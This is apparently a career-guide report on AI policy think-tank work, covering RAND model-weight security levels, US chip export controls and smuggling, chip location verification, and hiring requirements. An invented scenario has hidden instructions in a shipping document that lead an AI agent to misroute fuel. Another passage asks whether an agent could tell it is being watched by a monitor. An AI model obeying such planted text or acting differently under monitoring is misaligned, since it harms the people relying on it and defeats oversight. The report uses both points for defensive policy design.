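RAND's profile of Nevo describes his work on weights as a standard that many frontier AI labs now use. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is independent evidence for part of that claim, because it uses RAND's levels to set security goals for Google's models. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", its own level, which adds to SL2 protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It reserves SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams.

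Google adopted RAND's goals without the concrete measures, and quoted RAND's caution that they are not a compliance regime. A company can therefore claim to meet one of RAND's levels while taking different measures from those RAND lists, and outsiders still have to find out which ones. The shared terms do make Google's choice easier to examine, because they give critics a specific claim to dispute. Google acknowledges that state hackers might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but argues against protecting it more heavily because of automated defences and the harm to innovation. It adds that its actual security may often exceed the recommended level.

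In Europe, the Code of Practice lists the RAND report as an example of the guidance companies should compare their security against. In the United States, NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, scheduled a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" and another on SL5 for its July workshop on AI data centres. The SL5 speaker came from a task force that is writing a technical standard for that level. The task force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Official American guidance was still at an early stage that month. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covered only the computing systems and described a security framework for the whole data centre as unfinished.

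RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to the techniques that make AI systems better and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Someone can pass on a technique in a short conversation, so protecting it depends much more on limiting what each employee knows. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being. By August 2026 its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offered a design for SL5 buildings for running finished models, using proven technology. These buildings have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response.

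All this is better evidence of influence than most think tanks can show, since companies and governments name the report in their own documents. Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether model weights are safer, because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences and the most capable thieves often go unnoticed for years.

### Why unclear questions are hard to contract out

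A government agency that hires a contractor normally has to specify what it wants and how it will judge the result. When RAND began its study, an agency would have struggled to do this for model security because "secure" had no agreed meaning. Before the experts could score anything, RAND had to tell them to imagine a single operation against an average technology company with basic protections. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even without reaching them. Different assumptions would have produced different scores, and nobody could have written sensible assumptions into a contract without first doing a good part of the research.

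An agency can get around this by paying for an expert's time instead of a defined product. But choosing the expert is difficult for an office without people who know the subject, and the agency has to accept that the most useful finding may be that it asked the wrong question. Think tanks with donor funding and analysts on staff can change the question halfway through without renegotiating.

Contracting becomes much easier once somebody has settled the terms. A company can hire testers to check its defences against the SL3 list. RAND told applicants for a post in cyber evaluation that government agencies would commission many of their tests directly, and a buyer can describe a test of whether a model can break into a given network.

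### What employers require

Two RAND adverts show how much the technical depth of the work varies. In November 2025, RAND was looking for technical AI policy researchers to build forecasts, follow developments from power supply to model releases, and advise policymakers. By February 2026, it also wanted someone to lead a team that would build tests of how well AI models carry out each stage of a cyberattack. CSET had an advert online in July 2026 for a *Frontier AI Research Lead* to run a new team studying the most advanced models.

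| | RAND, technical policy researcher | RAND, cyber evaluation lead | CSET, frontier AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum education and experience | Master's, or bachelor's and 1 year | PhD and 3 years, master's and 6, or bachelor's and 8 | Graduate degree and at least 3 years in research and policy analysis |
| Programming | Possible duty, not a listed requirement | Required | Not a listed requirement |
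| Experience of building AI models | Preferred | Preferred | One of four accepted specialisms |
| Work to submit | Writing; code optional | Writing or code | Two pieces of writing |

RAND required its policy researchers to be able to explain complex technical topics to people without a technical background. It would accept candidates who didn't yet know about AI chips or data centres if they could learn quickly, and it listed China studies and public policy among the relevant degrees. It preferred but didn't require an aptitude for quantitative modelling, even though forecasting was one of the likely duties.

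CSET put similar weight on explanation. Its frontier AI lead would have to interpret machine learning research and turn it into clear advice, but could qualify through knowledge of safety debates, computing needs or Chinese AI without ever having trained a model. Applicants had to do a small sample of this work by describing a recent development in advanced AI and explaining why it mattered for policy. In September 2026, CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* described another post, whose duties included comparing what AI can do with what military and security users need, briefing policymakers, and representing the research area in meetings with funders.

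For the cyber evaluation post, by contrast, RAND wanted at least six years of engineering experience and six of technical management, plus experience with simulated attacks or in developing offensive tools. The lead had to know how to build the test, because a flawed test could lead a government to believe that a dangerous model was safe.

### Whether modest credentials are enough

80,000 Hours says that people with fairly modest technical credentials, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning, often find that Washington values their knowledge highly. It attributes this partly to a shortage of technical people in policy work. It also says that explaining ideas clearly to non-experts often matters more than being at the frontier of research.

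RAND's 2025 advert supports the claim quite well. A computer science graduate with one year of relevant work could meet the educational minimum, and people who had never built a model could still apply. The CSET post supports only part of the claim. It required moderate technical skill, but also a graduate degree, a research record and the ability to manage others, so a programmer with only a bachelor's degree would not have qualified.

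The evaluation lead is the clearest exception, because the job called for a long record in engineering and management that would rule out most recent graduates, including many with doctorates. A PhD was only one of three ways to qualify. RAND would also take a bachelor's degree with eight years of experience, and it even accepted degrees in political science and international relations. 80,000 Hours does allow for such cases, saying that some roles need advanced degrees and that technical governance research takes many of the same skills as AI safety research.

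The claim is therefore fairly accurate for junior posts that consist mainly of analysis and explanation, but not for posts that involve building evaluations or leading a team. Adverts also list only the minimum requirements, so an applicant who meets them may still lose to someone with far more experience.

### AI systems as analysts

RAND describes CAST's project to develop AI analysts in one sentence on the centre's research page, without explaining which tasks the systems do now or who checks their work. William Marcellino, who directs the development of AI tools elsewhere in the organisation, described several in RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026). One collects and scans existing research on a topic, another answers questions from thousands of RAND reports, and a third finds patterns in the transcripts of 100 or 200 interviews.

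Marcellino expected humans to be necessary "for a long time", because models could be brilliant at one task and foolish at the next. He also said models could not really do mathematics. Five months later Nevo, at the same organisation, described "an incredibly rapid pace of improvement in mathematics", so forecasts of which tasks analysts will keep deserve some caution.

There is little public evidence so far that the tools have changed staff roles. In June 2026, RAND advertised for a policy research resident at CAST whose work would include literature reviews, interviews and monitoring new developments. Marcellino's tools already do much of this, yet RAND still wanted a person for it. Some of the evidence in the weights study came from experts describing attacks that had never become public. One reason to keep a person in the role may be that such experts are unwilling to share what they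 know with a machine.

Junior analysts probably have the most to lose, since reading the literature and sorting interviews is also how they learn the subject. RAND researchers Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) saw a similar danger in military intelligence. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, they advised the US Air Force to plan for the possibility that its analysts' skills would deteriorate as they came to rely on AI, and suggested building special datasets for them to train on.

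## What semiconductor and compute specialists do

Semiconductor and compute specialists study what the chips used for frontier AI can do, who makes them, where they go after sale and what a government could do about any of this. Much of their work concerns American export controls, where a small change in a technical definition can determine whether a company may sell billions of dollars' worth of goods.

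### Why chips became a policy lever

Chips appeal to governments because they are physical and countable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, sets out this argument. Large collections of AI chips are hard to hide because they fill big buildings and use as much electricity as a town. Two companies also can't use the same chip for different jobs at full speed.

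Few firms can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all the fast memory they use. A government that can influence these firms and their equipment suppliers can affect the supply of chips almost everywhere.

Controls on chips have limits. A chip is small enough to carry in a suitcase, and a company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them in another country. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a number of chips that looks harmless one year may be enough to train a worrying model a few years later.

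### What a specialist has to know

RAND's *Research Analyst* advert, published in April 2025 for a technical AI policy analyst, gave an unusually full list of useful knowledge. It covered chip specifications, supercomputer design, how efficiently companies use their hardware in training, manufacturing equipment, and China's chipmakers and AI companies. Each of these subjects bears on a decision officials have to make.

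| Subject | Policy question |
|---|---|
| Processing performance | Where should the limit for exports be? |
| Memory | Could a chip that is slow at training still be very good at running finished models? |
| Interconnect (links between chips) | Could a buyer make up for weaker chips by connecting many of them? |
| Manufacturing equipment | Which machines does China still need from abroad, and for how long? |
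| Data centres | Who is using the chips in a building, and from which country? |
| Supply chains | Which middlemen handle the chips, and would sales to China leave fewer for American buyers? |

Memory and interconnect matter because a chip often spends time waiting for data. Companies train a frontier model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave expensive processors idle. When a finished model runs, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and for a single user the speed of that reading often limits how fast the model generates text.

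### The A100, the A800 and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) created a new entry, 3A090, on the American export control list for high-performance chips. Most applications to send these chips to China would face a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse unless they had a good reason not to. The entry covered only chips whose connections to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), and that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance.

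That score, which the Commerce Department renamed total processing performance (TPP) in 2023, is simple to calculate:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The legal definition counts combined multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, but chip companies already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so their published speeds can be used without doubling. The formula also multiplies by the number of bits, which makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable, because a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones and each counts half as much.

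Nvidia lists its A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, or 4% above the limit. The A100's links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions and Nvidia could no longer sell it in China without a licence.

In November 2022 Nvidia disclosed a substitute, the A800. It had the same processing speed and TPP, but its links carried only 400 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell the A800 without one. The slower links were a handicap for training on thousands of chips at once, but made no difference to a job that fitted on one. Nvidia made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, called the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

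In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped interconnect speed from the definition. As the National Law Review explained, a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the existing performance limit or a new limit on "performance density":

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only area made with modern transistor designs counts in the density calculation. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power. If an A100 were cut into three equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But the A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so the whole chip and each piece would have a density of about 6.0. The 2023 rule would cover all three pieces, because it applied to any data centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density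 of at least 5.92.

| Treatment under the 2023 rule | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required, usually refused for China | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence required, usually refused for China | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Exporter must at least notify the government first | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Exporter must at least notify the government first | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

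The A800 now needed a licence because of its TPP alone. Nvidia responded with the H20, made from the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but with much of the processing power removed. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 points below the level at which Nvidia would have had to notify the government. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, also below the relevant limit.

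| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 | Free | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | about 4,000 | Would have been free | Free |

The H20 has less than half of the A100's processing power, but its memory is twice as fast and its links to other chips are faster too. If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second and an A100 about 29 times, so the H20 could produce tokens for one user up to twice as fast. The 2023 rule therefore kept Chinese companies from buying the best chips for training but still let them buy a very good one for running models. This mattered more once companies began to build "reasoning" models, which produce thousands of tokens before they answer.

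### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory speed, its interconnect speed or a combination of the two. The administration relented that summer, and in December President Trump announced he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200.

In January 2026, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data centre contractor Introl, puts the H200's TPP at 15,832, which is more than six times the H20's. AMD's competing MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, less than 1% below the limit. It looks very much as though officials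 chose the products first and then set the limits to fit them.

The January rule also imposed conditions, several of which would be hard to check without specialist knowledge:

- The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers.
- Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of the number shipped for use in the United States.
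- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are what the exporter claims.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The cap on shipments could matter a great deal, because Nvidia would have had to ship four million H200s to American customers to fill the orders for two million that Chinese companies reportedly placed for 2026. But Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China by December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It was still earning $2.4 billion a quarter there from less advanced chips.

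### Remote access and the defence bill

All these limits apply to chips that cross a border. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security does not regard cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau require licences for remote use and punish violations. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, it would apply where a use of the chips could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

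80,000 Hours cites the vote as evidence of overwhelming support for chip controls in both parties. But the House can't make law alone, and the bill would only have given officials a power they could decline to use. Over the year its supporters and their allies turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act, which would limit sales of the most advanced chips, into the Senate's version, as reported in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

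A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, strengthened the push in the autumn. American officials accused a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denied. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (the full statement is in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott had approved the chip measures for the defence bill shortly before the hearing began.

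House Republicans released the bill's text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes an analysis by Chris McGuire, a former official at Biden's National Security Council. He reads the bill as banning exports of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for 18 months and making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The remote access provision is stronger than the January bill's. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

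The defence bill includes two other measures that would create work for specialists. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track chips abroad. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and Faisal reports that those allies would have 150 days to align their rules. Negotiators softened the rules on repairs. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, would need American permission to service restricted equipment in China but would not face a complete ban. How much that compromise matters depends on how long the equipment keeps working without ASML's engineers, which few people outside the industry could say.

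### Estimating how many chips are smuggled

Export limits achieve little if buyers can get the chips anyway. Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird of IAPS considered possible smuggling routes, quantities and countermeasures in *AI Chip Smuggling into China* (2023). In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025), Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

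The range is enormous because there are no good records. Analysts have to work from press investigations, court cases, online offers and what traders are willing to tell them. Trade figures can badly mislead an analyst who treats them as a measure of smuggling. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia reported that 18% of its revenue came from customers billed in Singapore but less than 2% came from goods shipped there, since many companies handle their invoices through Singapore.

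If the median estimate of 140,000 chips is right and all of them were H100s, which have the same TPP as the H200, they had about as much processing power as 936,000 H20s. The research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast that Nvidia would sell just over a million H20s, its main legal product, in China that year. On these assumptions, smuggling added nearly as much processing power as legal H20 sales. At the low end, 10,000 chips, it would have added less than 7% as much. The evidence can't show which figure is closer to the truth, which an official would want to know when deciding whether to spend money on enforcement.

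Court cases give a firm but low minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Prosecutors unsealed a case in December 2025 that involved $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. It would take 26 cases of that size to reach the median estimate for a single year.

Nvidia long disputed that smuggling was a problem. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips, and the company later argued that building data centres from smuggled chips made no technical or economic sense because Nvidia would not service them. In December 2026 Huang told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but he maintained that Nvidia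 had complied with the controls. His admission supports the think tanks' claim that smuggling was happening, but not any particular estimate of its size.

### Checking where a chip is

Think tanks have also worked on ways for a chip to help prove where it is or how its owner is using it. The simplest idea, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne examined for IAPS in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), uses the speed of light:

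1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance.

Suppose a company has permission to use its chips in Kuala Lumpur, and the server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

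The method has weaknesses. Slow networks can make an honest customer look like a smuggler, so the servers need to be fairly near the chips. Someone who extracted the secret key could move the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply in its place. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The server would then get no reply, a sign that something may be wrong but not of where the chip went, so officials would need to inspect the site. Location checks also don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips that stay in Malaysia.

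RAND researchers led by Gabriel Kulp considered more ambitious designs in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). Under "offline licensing", a chip would stop working after a set amount of use unless its owner obtained a new code. Under "fixed set", a chip would communicate at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that buyers could not combine many small purchases into one huge computer. That would directly address the worry behind the old interconnect limit. Both designs require much more of the hardware than a location check does, and attackers who physically possess a chip have plenty of time to look for flaws in it. Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), for CNAS, that many chips already contain much of the necessary technology, though it would need strengthening against such attackers.

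The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, read the version that a House committee passed in March and found that officials could choose "periodic on-site audits" instead of any technical check. Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, and notes that nuclear inspectors give little or no notice for this reason. This seems a fair criticism of an audit-only scheme. The bill would also give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. That is not obviously too long for a technical scheme, since rushing a security feature onto millions of chips could itself be dangerous.

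### Objections to the controls

That danger is Nvidia's main argument against building controls into hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches and backdoors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way in and turned out to have security flaws. The argument is strong against offline licensing, because someone who took over the licensing system could turn off other people's computers. It is weaker against location checks, which don't require the ability to turn a chip off. Days before the December hearing, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Nvidia evidently now accepts some tracking,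 at least in software it controls.

Huang's broader objection is that the controls hurt American companies and help Chinese ones. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Chinese customers who can't rely on Nvidia have a reason to buy from Huawei, and programmers then get used to Huawei's software. Flynn gave much the same warning at CSET in 2020, so the concern is shared beyond companies that want the revenue.

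Supporters of the controls reply that China was determined to replace American chips anyway, and that selling it more chips would give its AI companies computing power now without keeping them dependent for long. The disagreement is largely about how quickly Chinese factories could make enough good chips. The controls would cause a lasting shortage if that took many years, but if it happened soon, the United States would have given up the market for a brief advantage. This is why IAPS and RAND both study China's efforts to make its own AI chips, and why controls on manufacturing equipment affect the case for controls on chips.

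The Chinese government objects to the measures for another reason, calling the plan to put them in the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The MATCH Act would indeed impose costs on Dutch and Japanese companies for the sake of an American policy. According to Faisal, ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so the Dutch government has an obvious reason to resist.

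### Which backgrounds employers want

None of the compute posts that IAPS and RAND advertised in 2025 and 2026 required experience in the chip industry. In its *Researchers / Senior Researchers* advert, IAPS asked for a year of experience in research, policy, investigation or technical work. Journalists and intelligence analysts could qualify through investigative work, which makes sense for a team that studies smuggling. IAPS preferred technical applicants to have worked with semiconductors, chip design or secure computing, but did not require it.

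| Post | Minimum experience | Knowledge of chips | Industry experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS researcher, 2025 | 1 year | Preferred in technical applicants | Not required |
| IAPS head of compute policy, 2025 | 6 years, and management of a team | One of several preferred specialisms | Accepted, not required |
| RAND technical analyst, April 2025 | Master's, or bachelor's and 5 years, or equivalent | Preferred | Preferred, at frontier AI companies |
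| RAND AI policy resident, April 2026 | PhD, master's and 3 years, or bachelor's and 5 | Semiconductors one of several accepted research subjects | Not listed |

Even the head of the IAPS team did not need to be a chip specialist. In its *Senior Research Manager* advert, IAPS told applicants they need not be expert in everything because staff and outside experts could help. RAND gave a long list of technical subjects, all under "preferred". Its *AI Policy Resident* (2026) advert listed economics, law and public policy among the relevant degrees, though that post covered AI security and policy more generally and did require a basic understanding of computing infrastructure. The CNAS research assistant post in compute and semiconductors was junior, so it is unlikely to have gone to an experienced chip engineer.

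Employers have practical reasons not to insist on chip-design experience. RAND offered its analysts between $70,400 and $209,000 across five grades, and 80,000 Hours warns that the gap with industry pay widens with seniority, so a think tank that required experienced chip designers might get few applicants. Much of the work doesn't need them either, since anyone who is careful with numbers can calculate a chip's TPP from a published data sheet, and a reporter may be better than an engineer at finding out who owns a company in Singapore.

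Industry experience is more valuable for predicting what a company will do next. Someone who had designed chips would probably have noticed in 2022 that Nvidia could slow the A100's links without changing the rest of the chip. Industry experience also matters for on-chip verification, where a researcher has to judge whether an attacker could extract a key from the hardware. Think tanks can ask outside engineers, but many of the most knowledgeable people work for Nvidia or its customers.

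Skills outside engineering can also help applicants. RAND preferred people who could do research in Chinese, since much of the evidence about Chinese chipmakers is in Chinese. It also preferred people who had worked in or advised the US government. For applicants without government experience, 80,000 Hours says that one substantial, widely read analysis of a subject such as hardware can quickly establish its author's credibility.

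## What generalists and research managers do

A chip specialist can work out which products a lower limit on memory speed would catch, but someone still has to judge whether that limit would do more good than harm, find the official who could impose it, and make the case in two pages. Think tanks give much of this work to generalists.

The word "generalist" can confuse applicants, because people in AI safety also use it for staff who don't do research. Topaz, agucova and Bates, in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, use it for programme managers, operations staff and chiefs of staff. A think tank that advertises a research post for a generalist wants a researcher, but that researcher will rely heavily on these non-research staff.

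### What employers mean by a generalist

In September 2026 IAPS wanted to hire up to two generalists for its Frontier Security team, which works on autonomous cyber agents, on defence and the government's dealings with AI companies, and on preparing for AI incidents. It told applicants that it valued fluency in AI governance and technical AI safety concepts more than experience in a specific domain. A nuclear deterrence expert who had never thought about AI would presumably have had a harder time getting hired than someone who knew the AI debates well but had never worked on defence.

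The technical part of that fluency is quite demanding. IAPS listed evaluations, AI agents, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and AI control (ways of safely using a model that may be working against its operators). It didn't ask for programming or a technical degree, and would consider people who had shown they could master complex technical subjects quickly.

Suppose a company reports that its monitoring software catches 95% of the forbidden actions an AI agent attempts. A generalist should think to ask whether the agent could tell it was being watched, and whether the missed 5% were trivial or the most dangerous actions, even without knowing how to build the software. Someone who can't ask such questions can't tell which of a company's figures to trust, and is likely to write poor rules as a result.

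IAPS said that knowledge of military procurement, cyber operations or crisis stability would be valuable, so candidates with one of these specialisms as well as general fluency probably had an advantage. The salary ran from $71,000 to $200,000 across two grades, and IAPS expected people in the higher grade to take more responsibility for choosing and completing projects.

### Policy development on an invented example

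Much of a generalist's work is policy development, which means turning an aim into a specific proposal that a named institution could carry out. IAPS wants people who can "back-chain" from a threat to a policy, working backwards from the harm to something an official could do about it. For example, suppose the American military plans to let AI agents choose supply routes and place orders.

The researcher begins by describing the threat precisely enough for someone to disagree with it, which means saying more than "AI agents could be dangerous." For example, an enemy could hide instructions in a shipping document. An AI agent reads the document and sends fuel to the wrong base, and nobody notices for two days because the agent's orders look like everyone else's.

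The aim comes next, and the proposal should be able to achieve it. Nobody can promise that an agent will never obey a hidden instruction, so a more modest aim is that officers can spot a false order within an hour, cancel it and stop the agent.

Then the researcher looks for an institution with the authority to act. 80,000 Hours separates formal powers, such as making rules and controlling money, from informal ones, such as coordinating others. The proposal should go to the Department of Defense, which an executive order renamed the Department of War in September 2025, because it decides how the military uses AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, could help design the safeguards, but it doesn't decide what the military buys. White House staff could press for the safeguards but would rely on others to carry them out. Congress could add a requirement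 to the annual defence bill, where it would compete with hundreds of other proposals. Within the department, the researcher also has to find the office that writes contract terms for logistics software, and ask somebody who has worked there whether people follow the official procedure.

A first draft might require suppliers to give each agent its own login, record every action in a log the agent can't alter, and provide a control that stops the agent at once.

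The researcher then takes the draft to people who are likely to dislike it. A supplier says the logs will be expensive. A supply officer points out that stopping an agent in the middle of an operation could leave troops without fuel. A security specialist warns that spies would want to steal a complete record of military supplies. The researcher can use each of these objections to improve the draft, for example by adding a backup run by humans and limits on who may read the logs. But the researcher may also learn that the agents will only suggest routes while officers place the orders. That would remove most of the threat, and the proposal might not be worth pursuing, so it is better to find out in the first week.

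The result is a memo that an official can read in a few minutes:

> The proposed decision is to require separate logins, secure logs and a stop control in new contracts for AI agents that can place supply orders. It is needed now because the department will sign the next contracts in six weeks. The requirements would cost about 2% of contract value, according to two suppliers, and existing contracts would not change. The main objection is that stopping an agent could delay supplies, so units would keep a backup run by humans and rehearse using it twice a year. The least certain point is how often attackers target these agents, because nobody has good figures.

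The steps call on different abilities. Judging whether the safeguards are worth having takes a broad view of AI risk, while finding the right office and contract clause takes patience with administrative detail, and people who enjoy one are often bored by the other. A researcher who could do all of this in Washington might also have to start again in London, where different offices hold the powers.

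### Long studies and quick memos

Someone who already knew the subject could write that memo in two or three days, but gathering the facts behind it would take much longer. A proper study might test how often agents follow hidden instructions, interview suppliers and contract officers, and compare how airlines record and report incidents. Nobody could do all that in the six weeks before the contracts, so the memo's writer would have to draw on an existing study or admit to guessing.

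Much of the strategic research by IAPS's International Strategy team is on issues it expects policymakers to focus on in a year or more, according to *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*, an IAPS advert from early 2026. Other members of the team read Chinese sources, often in Mandarin. One of their publications argues that China's 2017 AI plan did not include a goal of building artificial general intelligence. A colleague with a day to write a memo could cite that finding but would not have had time to establish it.

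Quick work also leaves less time to catch mistakes, which is one reason IAPS asks for "reasoning transparency", meaning that you show how you reached a conclusion and how sure you are of it. The line in the invented memo about its least certain point is an example. An official who knows which claim is weak can check it or allow for it. If a memo sounds equally confident about everything, it may be most misleading on the points that matter most.

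### What employers wanted in 2023

The fullest public account of what AI governance employers look for is still Sam Clarke's 2023 interview study, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field. The review found surprisingly little recent information to replace the study, though it notes that the situation may have changed a good deal since then.

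Clarke spoke to a small number of people who were hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies, and to two others about technical work. All the organisations wanted to hire people to develop policy. Demand was high because policy windows had begun to open more often, and supply was short partly because few people had both strategic judgement and a grasp of how an institution would carry out a policy. GovAI and the AI team at Rethink Priorities, from which IAPS grew, particularly wanted researchers who could set their own agenda and work with little supervision.

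Some of the interviewees also described where junior researchers fell short:

- They knew too few facts about the world, such as what powers an agency has, how companies train AI systems, or how the United States came to regulate cybersecurity.
- They spent too much effort on learning who was working on what in AI governance, which is useful but easy to pick up.
- Their writing held some of them back, although writing is easier to improve than reasoning.
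- Some had trouble breaking a complex question into parts.

Clarke called these points anecdotal, and even the main finding is hard to generalise from so few interviews. "Every organisation" may mean fewer than ten organisations. The results also weren't broken down by country, which matters for work that depends heavily on local institutions.

The complaint about facts has some later support. John Teichman of MATS Research, an organisation that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They thought candidates for governance posts most lacked policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Most of the interviews concerned technical research, so this finding also comes from a small group. But two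 studies about two years apart found much the same gap, which a newcomer can work to narrow.

### How the adverts of 2026 compare

| | Interviews, 2023 | Adverts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy development | Wanted by every organisation | Central to IAPS's security posts; one part of GovAI's research fellow post |
| Knowledge of AI | Roughly how modern systems work | IAPS security posts: fluency in control, evaluations and agents, or proof of fast learning |
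| Knowledge of who is doing what in the field | Useful, but easy to learn | "Strongly" valued in IAPS's international posts |
| Supervising others | A separate need, for research managers | Part of GovAI's research fellow post |

The demand for policy development has lasted. In summer 2026, GovAI was offering research fellows $134,500 to $170,000 to pursue their own agenda, inform policymakers, and write policy memos as well as academic papers. It also expected them to supervise junior researchers and bring new people onto their topic.

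The clearest change is in how much employers want candidates to know when they start. In 2023, employers told Clarke that people could easily learn who was doing what. By 2026, IAPS strongly valued knowledge of the main actors, the field's goals and constraints, and current policy efforts. Employers with thousands of applicants can ask for more, and there is more to know than in 2023. The comparison is rough because employers in interviews describe what they can't find, while their adverts list everything they would like. IAPS and GovAI also feature heavily in both columns, so the table shows little about how CNAS or RAND has changed.

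### Research managers

Research managers set priorities and supervise people, but the balance varies so much that jobs with the same title can be quite different.

GovAI's *Research Manager*, a 2025 job advert, describes a role that is more about supporting researchers than overseeing their research. The manager would help new researchers settle in, find them mentors, meet the one-year research scholars regularly, track progress towards goals, and organise seminars and retreats. GovAI had about 15 full-time researchers and expected to have more than 25 within a year or two. It considered research experience a strong advantage but required neither that nor much knowledge of AI governance.

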